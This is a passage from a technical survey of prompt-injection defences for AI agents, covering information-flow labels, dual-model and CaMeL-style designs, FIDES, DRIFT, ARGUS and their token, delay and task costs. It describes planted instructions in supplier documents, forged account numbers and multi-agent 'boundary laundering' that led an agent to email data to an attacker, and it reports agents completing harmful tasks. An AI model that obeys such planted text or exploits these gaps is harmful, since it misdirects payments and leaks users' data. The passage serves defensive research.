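Isolation rests on a rule about information flow: a context is only as trustworthy as its least trusted item. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, state the rule with labels. Every item carries the label T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and joining two labels gives U unless both are T. A context made of items *m*₁ to *m*ₙ therefore has the label

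*L*(context) = *L*(*m*₁) ⊔ *L*(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*m*ₙ)

where ⊔ is the join. Whatever the model writes takes the label of its whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped a reply. A program outside the model checks the label before each tool call. A simple policy allows payments and other consequential actions only from a trusted context.

The table shows the label throughout the office assistant's day, first with one shared thread and then with a planner that receives only the names of stored results.

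| Call | Newest item in a shared thread | Context | Newest item for a separate planner | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to summarise the supplier's mail | Trusted | Same request | Trusted |
| 2 | Folder listing, with outsiders' subject lines | Untrusted | Name of the stored listing | Trusted |
| 3 | Supplier's document | Untrusted | Name of the stored document | Trusted |
| 4 | Model's summary, then request for a room | Untrusted | Name of the stored summary, then the request | Trusted |
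| 40 | Request to pay the invoice | Untrusted | Same request | Trusted |

The shared thread loses its trusted label at call 2, before the assistant opens the document, because anyone can write a subject line. The request at call 40 is trusted, but it arrives in an untrusted context, so the policy blocks the payment even if the supplier's document contains nothing malicious.

Once a thread is untrusted, adding more messages never makes it trusted again. Deleting the document doesn't either, because the summary and everything else the model wrote after reading it are also untrusted. The harness has to remove the document and all of that text, or start a new thread. A compaction summary of an untrusted thread is also untrusted, and so is a note that the agent saved from one. If a memory system stores the note without its untrusted label, the note will enter the next thread as trusted text.

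Costa and colleagues also describe finer labels. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written a piece of text, and combining two texts combines the lists. A company could then let a thread containing text from the finance team trigger payments, but not one containing text from a supplier. A confidentiality label lists who may read a text, and combining two texts keeps only the people on both lists. A confidentiality rule limits where the agent can send information in its context, but it doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent.

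Some researchers have tried to relax the strict rule of labelling every reply according to the whole context. One method finds the messages that influenced a reply, generates the reply again from those alone, and labels the new reply according to them. This would help with the meeting room, which has nothing to do with the supplier, but not with the payment if the account number comes from the document.

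### A privileged and a quarantined model

Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed an early design for keeping untrusted content out of the planner's context. The design divides the assistant into two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores each result under a variable name, and gives the privileged model only the name.

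When the employee asks for a summary, the privileged model requests the document, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the text into a request to the quarantined model, stores the answer as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model ends with an instruction to show VAR2 to the employee, without the summary entering its context. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

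In this design, a planted instruction meant to take effect when the employee says thanks is not in the privileged model's context when the thanks arrives. That context contains only the employee's messages, the model's own outputs and some variable names. A developer could easily undo this protection by building a harness that shows the employee the contents of VAR2 and then saves the displayed reply as an assistant message. The instruction would then be in the privileged model's context on the next turn. In the Gemini attacks, a copy of the planted text entered the thread in the same way, because the assistant's reply included it. Willison warned that a single mistake of this kind would waste all the other protection, and called the solution "pretty bad" because of its complexity and the poorer experience for users.

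### CaMeL

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which fixes a flaw in Willison's design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw using a request to send Bob a document when his address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make that model return a different one. The privileged model then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

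CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a short program before any tool runs. For the supplier's invoice, the program might fetch the latest invoice, have the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and pay that amount to that account. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, so an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

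An example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. The invoice program violates it on both counts. CaMeLoT, their extension, checks the program before it runs, so it could reject this one without fetching the invoice. It also returns the failing path so that the planner can write a better program. That program could take the account number from the company's own supplier register. The amount would still come from the invoice, so the operator would have to relax the rule for amounts or ask the employee to confirm them. An employee can probably judge an amount better than an unfamiliar account number.

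Without any policies, CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining the agent's tool calls to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. If the plan has a branch that pays overdue invoices immediately, a supplier can still trigger it by marking an invoice overdue.

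Delayed instructions lose most of their effect in CaMeL because the planner writes a new program for each request. A program written in response to "thanks" contains no payment. At step 40, however, the employee does ask for a payment, and the quarantined model has to read the invoice again to find the account number. An instruction planted in the invoice could then affect the quarantined model, but only by changing the account number it returns.

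### FIDES

CaMeL's planner fixes the whole program in advance. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides any field of a result that would lower the context's label. In a mail listing, the planner might see the dates, which the mail system writes, while variable names replace the subject lines and message bodies. The planner can still find the newest message.

When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, the harness fills in the real value together with its label. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body. The agent can then send a colleague a summary of some emails, even though an outsider's text influences the summary.

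The planner can also query a quarantined model about a hidden value and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no or a fixed list of options. The harness enforces the restriction while the model writes, and the answer's label records both its type and its source. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of the latest emails requests a meeting. The planner submits a yes-or-no question about the emails and reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the event's details into a variable that the planner never reads.

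A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a 16-digit account number carries about 53 bits. Both are too small to hold a useful instruction, but the account number is enough to identify any account the attacker owns.

The planner may read a variable in full, but the planner's context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy blocks consequential tools from that point. In tests with GPT-4o, now several generations old, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of AgentDojo's attacks. FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from reading a variable and acting on it. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any. The checks provided the security, and hiding tool results in variables mainly let the agent keep working after it had fetched untrusted text.

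These attacks all acted within a single request. A delayed instruction should fail in FIDES as long as it stays in a variable, because the planner never reads it. If the planner opens the variable, the instruction enters its thread and may take effect on a later turn, but the policy would still block the payment as long as the harness keeps the thread's label between requests. If the harness reset the label with each new user message, it would repeat Google's 2023 mistake, when Gemini's block on sensitive tools ended with the turn.

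The labels also have to be right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. This gave a clear baseline for the test, but a company that doesn't know its attackers can't label fields this way. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The planner saw an unusually large amount and changed the password without opening the hidden subject line. The policy allowed this because everything the planner had read was labeled trusted, even though anyone who can send a customer money also chooses the amount.

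### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the planner from tool results. Before any tool runs, the planner uses the user's request to write the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task and a checklist of the values each call may take. A different agent then carries out the task and reads the tool results.

If that agent departs from the sequence, the system allows the unexpected call when the tool only reads data. For tools that change data or contact outsiders, a validator, which is also a language model, judges whether the call fits the user's request. If the call doesn't fit, the system asks the user. A third component, the isolator, looks for instructions in each tool result that conflict with the user's request and removes them before the result enters the agent's memory.

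In AgentDojo, 30.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded without a defence and 2.1% with the fixed plan alone. Letting the validator approve departures from the plan raised the rate to 5.4%, and adding the isolator lowered it to 1.4%. With the isolator alone, the rate was 9.0%. Approving departures helps the agent deal with surprises, but attackers can exploit it. Attacks written to fool the isolator raised the overall rate only to about 2%, although they succeeded 7.6% of the time in the banking tasks.

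Those attacks also took effect immediately, and a delayed instruction could get past the isolator more easily. An instruction about future payments doesn't clearly conflict with a request to summarise a document. If the isolator leaves it in place, it will still be in the agent's memory at step 40. A payment triggered by "thanks" would depart from the plan, so the validator would have a good chance of stopping it. When the employee asks for a payment, however, the plan includes one. The checklist can specify the account number only if the employee gave it. Otherwise, a number taken from the document would probably pass validation.

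### Fresh-context workers and the operating-system analogy

In a simpler form of separation, each reading task goes to a worker with a fresh context, as with Anthropic's subagents, and the planner receives only the worker's report.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare this to an operating system, which gives each program its own memory and lets programs exchange data only through explicit channels such as files and pipes. In their analogy, the language model is an untrusted user, the harness is the kernel that decides what the user may do, tools are system calls, and the context is memory. The harness therefore has to enforce its rules even if an attacker fully controls the model.

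In May 2026, researchers examined four open-source personal agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found no deliberate policy for isolating contexts in any of them. Tools called one after another shared a context, and older text was separated only by accident, when a summary replaced it. In tests, mostly with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B, one user could extract another user's data from all four agents. In the three agents where the test applied, a malicious skill could write directly into memory. The researchers used recommended default settings and left out coding agents such as Claude Code, which run in more controlled environments.

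Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, labelling pieces of text with their source, and running each skill in a fresh context with narrow permissions. They also suggest summarising or sanitising a tool's output before the next tool receives it. The analogy with operating systems is weakest here, because an operating system can refuse to run anything in memory marked as data, while a planner may follow an instruction in a worker's summary.

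Under the labelling rule, a report from a worker that has read the supplier's document is as untrusted as the document. The report is shorter and more neatly worded, which may make an attack less likely to succeed, but its label stays the same. A planted instruction is discarded with the worker's context unless the report repeats it.

Screening text before passing it on has the same limit. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets web pages offer tools to AI agents. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts a quarantined agent in front of a privileged one, which resembles the dual-model design. But the quarantined agent forwards any text it approves, so the planner still reads outsiders' words and the protection is only that of a filter. The system stopped all 80 injections hidden in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 hidden in tool results. In the other two cases, the privileged agent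 called a malicious tool because of its name before the inspection had finished. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could exploit the same gap deliberately.

### Valid values that are false

All of these designs let a corrupted account number through as a value. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security, which protects the values that go into the calls. Separating the models provides only control-flow integrity. A format check can't tell a false account number from a real one.

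Labels can catch what the format misses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of AI agents, includes an example in which the quarantined model extracts an email address from untrusted text and the address keeps its untrusted label. The accompanying theorem shows that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. A policy that requires a trusted recipient will therefore always stop a payment to an account number taken from the supplier's document, even when the number is genuine, because the label records only where the number came from.

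CaMeL can then ask the employee to approve the unfamiliar recipient. The employee may still be unable to check the number, but the question now concerns one value in a known payment, and the planner cannot have been misled into treating it as already approved.

This protection depends on tools whose arguments describe the action, such as a payment tool that takes the recipient as an argument, which a policy can then check. If the assistant instead operates the bank's website with a mouse, its tool call is a click at some position on the screen, and nothing in the call shows whether the click confirms a payment or closes a window. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* gives this as one reason policies are hard to apply to agents that control a computer.

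The employee can also pass a false value to the planner. Suppose the quarantined model's summary includes a false new account number for the supplier. The planner never sees the summary, but the employee reads it and types the number into the payment request. Because the number now comes from the user, the system labels it as trusted. Willison's proposal assumed that users' messages are trustworthy, and he acknowledged that a user who copies untrusted text into the conversation defeats the design.

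### When the document decides the next step

An agent can't plan some tasks without reading untrusted content. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to do what Alice asked for in an email. An agent that treats the email purely as data can't carry out the request. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return. It did in 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks.

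Paying an invoice usually takes the same steps whatever the invoice contains, and only the values change. But when a user asks the assistant to deal with whatever a supplier has written, the steps depend on the message. The assistant might need to pay an invoice, dispute a charge, book a delivery or do nothing. FIDES can handle some of these requests with a fixed list. The planner lists the actions it foresees, and the quarantined model chooses among them. The supplier can then influence which action the assistant takes, but can't add a new one. If the right action isn't on the list, either the planner has to read the message and lose its trusted label, or a person has to step in.

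In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues classify CaMeL as a design for tasks whose steps can be determined from the user's request alone, and say that FIDES and DRIFT can handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. The difference arises because CaMeL finishes its program before reading any data, whereas FIDES and DRIFT can change their plans afterwards.

Weng and colleagues take the opposite approach and let the agent read everything. Their system, ARGUS, records which pieces of text led to each proposed action, marks suspicious passages, and allows the action only if the remaining passages justify it. On their own benchmark of 320 attacks closely tied to the surrounding task, ARGUS reduced the attacks' success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. It suits open-ended requests better than isolation does, but it has to judge from the text which passages are suspicious. If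 a forged notice of new bank details matched a genuine one, ARGUS would face the limit that Fei and colleagues proved.

### Reports written as instructions

Separation can also fail between agents that are each secure on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, an agent that queried a database, and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

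The database agent and the orchestrator both correctly kept the database's contents in variables that their planners never read. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into a written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the orchestrator as its user, so its planner read the whole request, including the planted instruction, as trusted text. The planner wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can request, any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole.

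Splitting an office assistant into a mail agent and a payment agent would not prevent the same attack if an orchestrator pasted the mail agent's report into the payment request. The planted instruction would reach the payment agent along with the order to pay, so the attacker would no longer need to wait for the employee.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for the parent's written instructions and one for labeled values derived from tools. The receiving planner reads only the instructions and refers to the values by name. In an extension of AgentDojo to several agents, tested with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last reduction matters more than its size suggests because an attacker who knows that one agent writes another's instructions can target that path, as the researchers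 did in their demonstration.

### Specialists who see only a fragment

Isolation gives each model less to read, which could make it harder for any of them to notice harm. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a related risk, in which the user is the attacker and gives the agents harmful requests directly. In the main arrangement, an orchestrator divided the request among specialists, each limited to one or a few kinds of action, such as clicking or filling in forms. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 100 harmful browser tasks, in per cent.

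| Arrangement | Refused at the planning stage | Harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75 | 10 |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 94 | 5 |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 40 | 38 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 43 | 27 |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 45 | 31 |
| Four specialists who all see the goal, no orchestrator | 78 | 7 |

Dividing the work among specialists roughly tripled or quadrupled the share of harmful tasks the system completed. Handing everything to a single executor halved it, so delegation alone did not cause the rise. Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to fragments that look harmless on their own, and the last row, where every specialist knew the goal, fits that explanation. But giving the orchestrator's specialists a full shared memory did not lower the share, which was 33% with the memory and 31% without it.

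The pattern varied with the task and the model. For writing malicious code, a chain in which each agent passed its work to the next was the worst arrangement, at 42.5% compared with 9.4% for a single agent. On harmful browser tasks, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% in any arrangement and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%, while the open-weight Qwen3-VL rose from 9% to 40% with two specialists. Models with strong safety training seem to lose much less of that safety when they see only part of a task.

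The study did not test injections, so it measures a different failure from the one in the supplier case. In a dual-model system, the planner still sees the employee's whole request and can refuse a harmful one, but it can't see anything odd about the supplier's notice. The quarantined model sees the notice but may not know that a payment depends on it, so neither model has all the information an ordinary agent would have. A strict boundary could also discard the kind of doubts that protected the agent in Dabirsiaghi's compaction tests.

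A developer could safely give the planner some information about untrusted content by having it ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a notice changes the supplier's bank details or contains instructions for an AI system. The planner would stop for a human check if the answer is yes. An attacker might manipulate the model into answering no, but the system would then be no worse off than without the question, provided that the policy on recipients applies whatever the answer.

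## What separation costs

Keeping the supplier's document out of the planner's context takes extra model calls, which use more tokens and time. An agent built this way also fails some tasks that an ordinary agent would finish, and developers have to write labels, policies and tool descriptions before the system works well. Published figures differ widely, mostly because research teams chose different models, tasks and baselines.

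### Tokens

CaMeL uses extra tokens to write a program for each request and to repair it when it won't run. DRIFT uses them for its planner, validator and isolator, and FIDES uses them to query the quarantined model.

The table gives results from four studies as multiples of the undefended agent's figure. Li and colleagues compared CaMeL and their own system, DRIFT, with an undefended agent on GPT-4o-mini. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL's input tokens on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) averaged over 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. *ActGuard* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, and counted each output token as four input tokens.

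| Model and benchmark | CaMeL | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 2.8 | |
| 15 open-weight models, AgentDojo | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentDyn | 2.0 | 1.3 |

CaMeL's cost depends partly on how well the model writes programs. In the CapLite tests, the final program failed to run in more than 15% of cases on 8 of the 15 models, even after up to ten rounds of repair, each of which needed another call. DRIFT's figure of 1.0 on the same models is misleading because DRIFT completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. *ActGuard* notes that a defence that rejects actions early can save tokens by leaving the task unfinished.

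A fairer measure is tokens per completed task, calculated by dividing the tokens used per task by the share of tasks completed under attack. This comes to about 56,000 for the undefended agent, 81,000 for DRIFT, 344,000 for CaMeL and 59,000 for CapLite, the system that Xu, Liu and Nakayama propose. Before reading any tool result, CapLite's planner commits to every action that changes data or contacts someone. Code then accepts a recipient or an amount only if the user's request states it. None of 13,935 attacks against CapLite succeeded. It used 17,100 tokens per task, while the undefended agent used 28,000, but it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent.

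*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of FIDES against a different baseline, an agent with the same policy checks but no variables or quarantined model. On GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.6 times as much for office tasks and 3.1 to 4.3 times as much for travel, banking and Slack tasks. The most expensive of these three groups averaged 3.3 cents per task. The researchers call the figures rough and had not tried to reduce the costs.

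### When a separate reader saves money

These multiples come from short benchmark tasks, where the agent stops soon after reading a document. In a long thread, the document adds to the cost of every later call, so having a subagent read it and return a short report can be cheaper.

Suppose the office assistant reads a document of *D* tokens and then makes 30 more calls in the same thread. Take the earlier prices of 1.25 for writing a token to the cache and 0.1 for reading it back, and a price of 5 for each token the model writes. In a shared thread, the document costs

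1.25*D* + 30 × 0.1*D* = 4.25*D*

A subagent reads its own prompt of 5,000 tokens and the document, then writes a report of 500 tokens. The report enters the main thread and stays there for the same 30 calls. The total is

1.25(5,000 + *D*) + 5 × 500 + 4.25 × 500 = 1.25*D* + 10,875

A 20,000-token document costs 85,000 in the shared thread and about 35,900 through a subagent. A 2,000-token document costs 8,500 and about 13,400. The two designs cost the same for a document of about 3,600 tokens, or several pages.

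The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Break-even size in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 3,600 |
| 100 later calls instead of 30 | 1,400 |
| 10 later calls instead of 30 | 9,900 |
| Subagent's prompt already in the cache | 1,700 |
| Cached reads at 0.05 | 6,800 |
| Cached reads at 0.025 | 13,000 |
| Subagent also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 7,000 |

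The fall in the price of cached reads has made a shared thread cheaper to run, which weakens the financial case for separation. At Claude Fable 5.2's read price, a subagent saves money only when the document is fairly long.

The example leaves out the planner's work in writing the assignment and any extra calls inside the subagent. It also assumes that one report is enough. If the employee later asks about something the report omitted, a new subagent has to read the document again. Two readings of the 20,000-token document cost about 71,800, still less than sharing it, but three cost about 107,600. If the second question comes while the subagent's context is still in the provider's cache, the follow-up costs only about 7,100.

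### Delay

A subagent starts with a prompt that the server has usually not processed before, so the employee waits while the model reads it from the beginning. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this wait in *SmoothAgent*, running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on their own servers. The main agent wrote an assignment of about 800 tokens, and the subagent then read it along with an 800-token system prompt and about 6,000 tokens of code. The wait for the first word of a reply rose sharply at delegation.

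The proposed remedy is for the server to process the subagent's system prompt, and then each piece of the assignment as the main agent writes it, before the subagent starts. This is possible because a model reads much faster than it writes. The technique cut the wait by about 62% on both models, averaged over delegation and three other ways of shortening or restructuring a context. It changes the software that runs the model, so a company that rents a model can use it only if the provider offers it.

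For CaMeL and DRIFT, most of the delay comes from extra calls during the task. *ActGuard* measured an average of 53.5 seconds per AgentDyn task without a defence, and about four times that with CaMeL (212 seconds) or DRIFT (237 seconds). *ToolFence* (2026) found a larger slowdown on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, where CaMeL took 81.7 seconds and the undefended agent took 6.3, a ratio of about 13. The AgentDojo tasks were much shorter, so writing and repairing CaMeL's program probably took up a larger share of the time.

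Some of this delay is avoidable. The FIDES planner asks the quarantined model one question at a time and runs one tool at a time, but Costa and colleagues point out that the system could group questions and run tools in parallel. In Kolluri's tests on GPT-4o, FIDES took 36 to 71% more turns (rounds of the agent loop) than the baseline. A planner could also send several subagents to read different documents at the same time, which can be faster than having one agent read them in sequence.

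### Lost tasks

The next table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. The FIDES figures were measured with policy checks on and averaged over AgentDojo's four environments.

| Defence | Model | Undefended agent | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 63.6 | 57.3 |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 63.6 | 38.4 |
| DRIFT | 15 open-weight models | 59.4 | 35.7 |
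| CaMeL | 15 open-weight models | 59.4 | 24.9 |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 84.3 | 50.0 |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and blocked all 629 attacks. Li's team and *ActGuard* both report that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. Li's team attributes this to AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, whose steps a planner can't write down in advance.

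Agents lose some tasks because the security policy blocks them and others because the model makes mistakes. In the FIDES tests, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment, as intended. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or opened something it didn't need. With policy checks off, which leaves mainly the mistakes, FIDES completed about 24 points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent on GPT-4o, but only about 6 points fewer on the reasoning model o1. A better model can therefore recover much of the loss from mistakes, but not the loss from the policy.

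The same pattern appears across the environments. With checks on, FIDES lost about 46 points in both banking and Slack, where more than 40% of tasks depend on what the tools return, and 16 points on office tasks, where only 5% do. Travel is an exception, with a loss of 29 points although only 10% of its tasks depend on tool results. The model was the main obstacle there, since replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised the completion rate from 41% to 68%.

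In DRIFT's tests, the fixed plan on its own reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 63.6% to 43.2%. Letting the validator approve departures from the plan raised it to 58.5%. The fixed and flexible versions did about equally well on tasks of one or two steps, but on tasks of three or more steps the fixed plan's success rate fell sharply while the flexible version's stayed steady.

Poor planning accounts for much of the loss on small models. In 43% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks, the committed plan lacked an action the task required. Larger models did not reliably write better programs for CaMeL. The share of cases without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased within the Gemma 4 family, but it showed no significant trend with capability across all 15 models in the CapLite tests.

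### Approvals as part of the price

Kolluri and colleagues object that all these comparisons use the wrong baseline. An undefended agent completes more tasks because nothing stops it, but few companies would let it send payments unsupervised. Many real agents ask a person before each consequential action, which takes that person's time. They therefore counted how many approvals each design needed and how many tasks it could finish without any.

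The table shows their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs. The ordinary agent asks for approval before every consequential action, and the others ask only when an action would break the policy. Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planner which labels and policies apply, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
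|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with labels and policy checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without any approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. In these tests, a company that would otherwise approve each payment by hand could separate the planner and complete just as many tasks. Prudentia did worse with the older GPT-4o, completing only 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. GPT-5's successors may handle variables better.

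Prudentia's planning used more tokens, so on GPT-4o it cost 4 to 10 times as much as the baseline with policy checks, up to 6.3 cents per task. Ten seconds of an employee's time at $40 an hour costs about 11 cents, so a design that avoids even one ten-second approval per task can pay for itself.

Part of the gain comes from a second kind of approval called endorsement. Suppose an email contains a list of ten jobs. After reading it, an ordinary labelled agent must ask the user before each job. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which relabels it as trusted, and then do all ten jobs without asking again.

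Endorsement is riskier when a planted instruction can take effect later. If the employee endorses the supplier's document and overlooks an instruction about later payments, that instruction enters the planner's thread with a trusted label, which would leave the policy no basis for blocking it at step 40. A harness could reduce this risk by limiting the endorsement to the current request and returning the document to a variable afterwards, but it would also have to remove anything the planner wrote after reading the document.

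### A policy that does not follow the user

Rigidity is a large drawback in itself. Progent, the authorizer that turns a user's request into a policy, normally writes the policy once per session. Fei and colleagues tested what happens when the user later asks for something else. They ran 60 AgentDojo sessions, 20 in each of three environments, with two requests per session and no injection or compaction. GPT-4o-mini was the agent and GPT-4o wrote the policies.

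The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the policy was fixed at the first request, and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. None of these sessions included an attack. A policy written for a request to summarise the supplier's mail would not normally permit a payment, so the assistant would fail at step 40 even if the invoice and the account number were genuine.

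Fixing the policy protects against a summary that enters the thread in the user's place, because Progent never reads the summary. But the user would have to start a new session for nearly every task, and most users would soon switch the authorizer off. The gate that Fei's team designed gives the same protection without fixing the policy, and its checks take 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request.

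### Engineering effort

Developers do much of the work of separation before the agent receives any requests. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the structure of the result by looking at it. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the result without seeing it, so it needs a description of what each tool returns. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it for every tool before CaMeL agents reached reasonable utility. They describe the task as modest and needed only once per set of tools. A comparison without the added descriptions would underestimate CaMeL's performance.

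Labels and policies take more judgement. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues chose a policy for each tool and wrapped the tools in code that labels each field of a result. They also tuned the planner's system prompt by hand on the office tasks. A company would also have to decide who can write to each field in its own databases and revisit those decisions whenever a tool changes.

CapLite reduces this work by deriving its policy from the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. A tool whose name and description start with verbs like "get" or "search" counts as read-only, and one that starts with "send" or "pay" counts as an action. CapLite refuses any tool it can't classify, so the agent can't use a badly named tool until someone renames it.

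A defence may not keep its benchmark performance when it is rebuilt for a different product. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command line. Neither clearly lowered the attack success rate, and Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by 64 to 75% relative to its previous value on three of the four models with utility figures. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations.

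Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an optimised CaMeL-style planner for computer use wrote plans that averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because it had to anticipate what might appear on the screen. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches.

### The dispute over shared context

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025) that splitting work among agents makes the work worse. Yan's two principles were to share context and to remember that actions carry implicit decisions. In a later interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), Yan gave the example of a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the scenery and another draws the bird, each has to choose a style, and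 the two styles may not match.

According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of Yan's argument, an agent should receive the full record of what other agents did, because a single message leaves out the decisions behind it. Taken literally, this is the opposite of isolation, since the supplier's document would reach the payment agent if the mail agent passed on its full record.

Anthropic published a more favourable account of multi-agent work in the same month. Its report, quoted on the Arize community forum, found that multi-agent systems did best on tasks with a lot of parallel work, too much information for one context, or many complex tools. Compared with a chat, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Some of this nearly fourfold difference between single agents and multi-agent systems probably reflects larger tasks, so it doesn't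 measure the overhead of separation alone.

Yan's position has since changed. Ten months after the first essay, Cognition announced in Yan's *Multi-Agents* that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents in a few specific ways. eChai Ventures' *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?* (2026) summarises the revised rule as allowing extra agents to research or review, provided that only one agent writes.

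That rule comes close to what a secure design needs. Several agents can read the supplier's mail, and one planner decides what to do. The remaining disagreement is over what the readers should send back. A fuller report helps the writer, which suits Cognition's purposes, but every sentence of free text in it is another chance for planted content to reach the planner.

Context can flow in the other direction without threatening integrity. A trusted planner can give a quarantined reader the employee's requests and its own earlier decisions without being exposed to anything the reader sees. This would answer part of Yan's objection, because the reader would know why the planner wants the information. The reader must have no tools, and the harness has to restrict where the reader's output can go, since an injected reader could copy the employee's private information into a summary meant for an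 outsider.

Sharing the planner's context with the reader can also be cheap. A reader that starts as a copy of a 44,000-token planner thread reads it from the cache for the price of 4,400 uncached input tokens, while writing a new 5,000-token prompt to the cache costs as much as 6,250. To use the cache, the harness has to leave the tool definitions at the start of the context unchanged, so it has to refuse the reader's tool calls in code instead of removing the tools.

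### Which workloads suit which design

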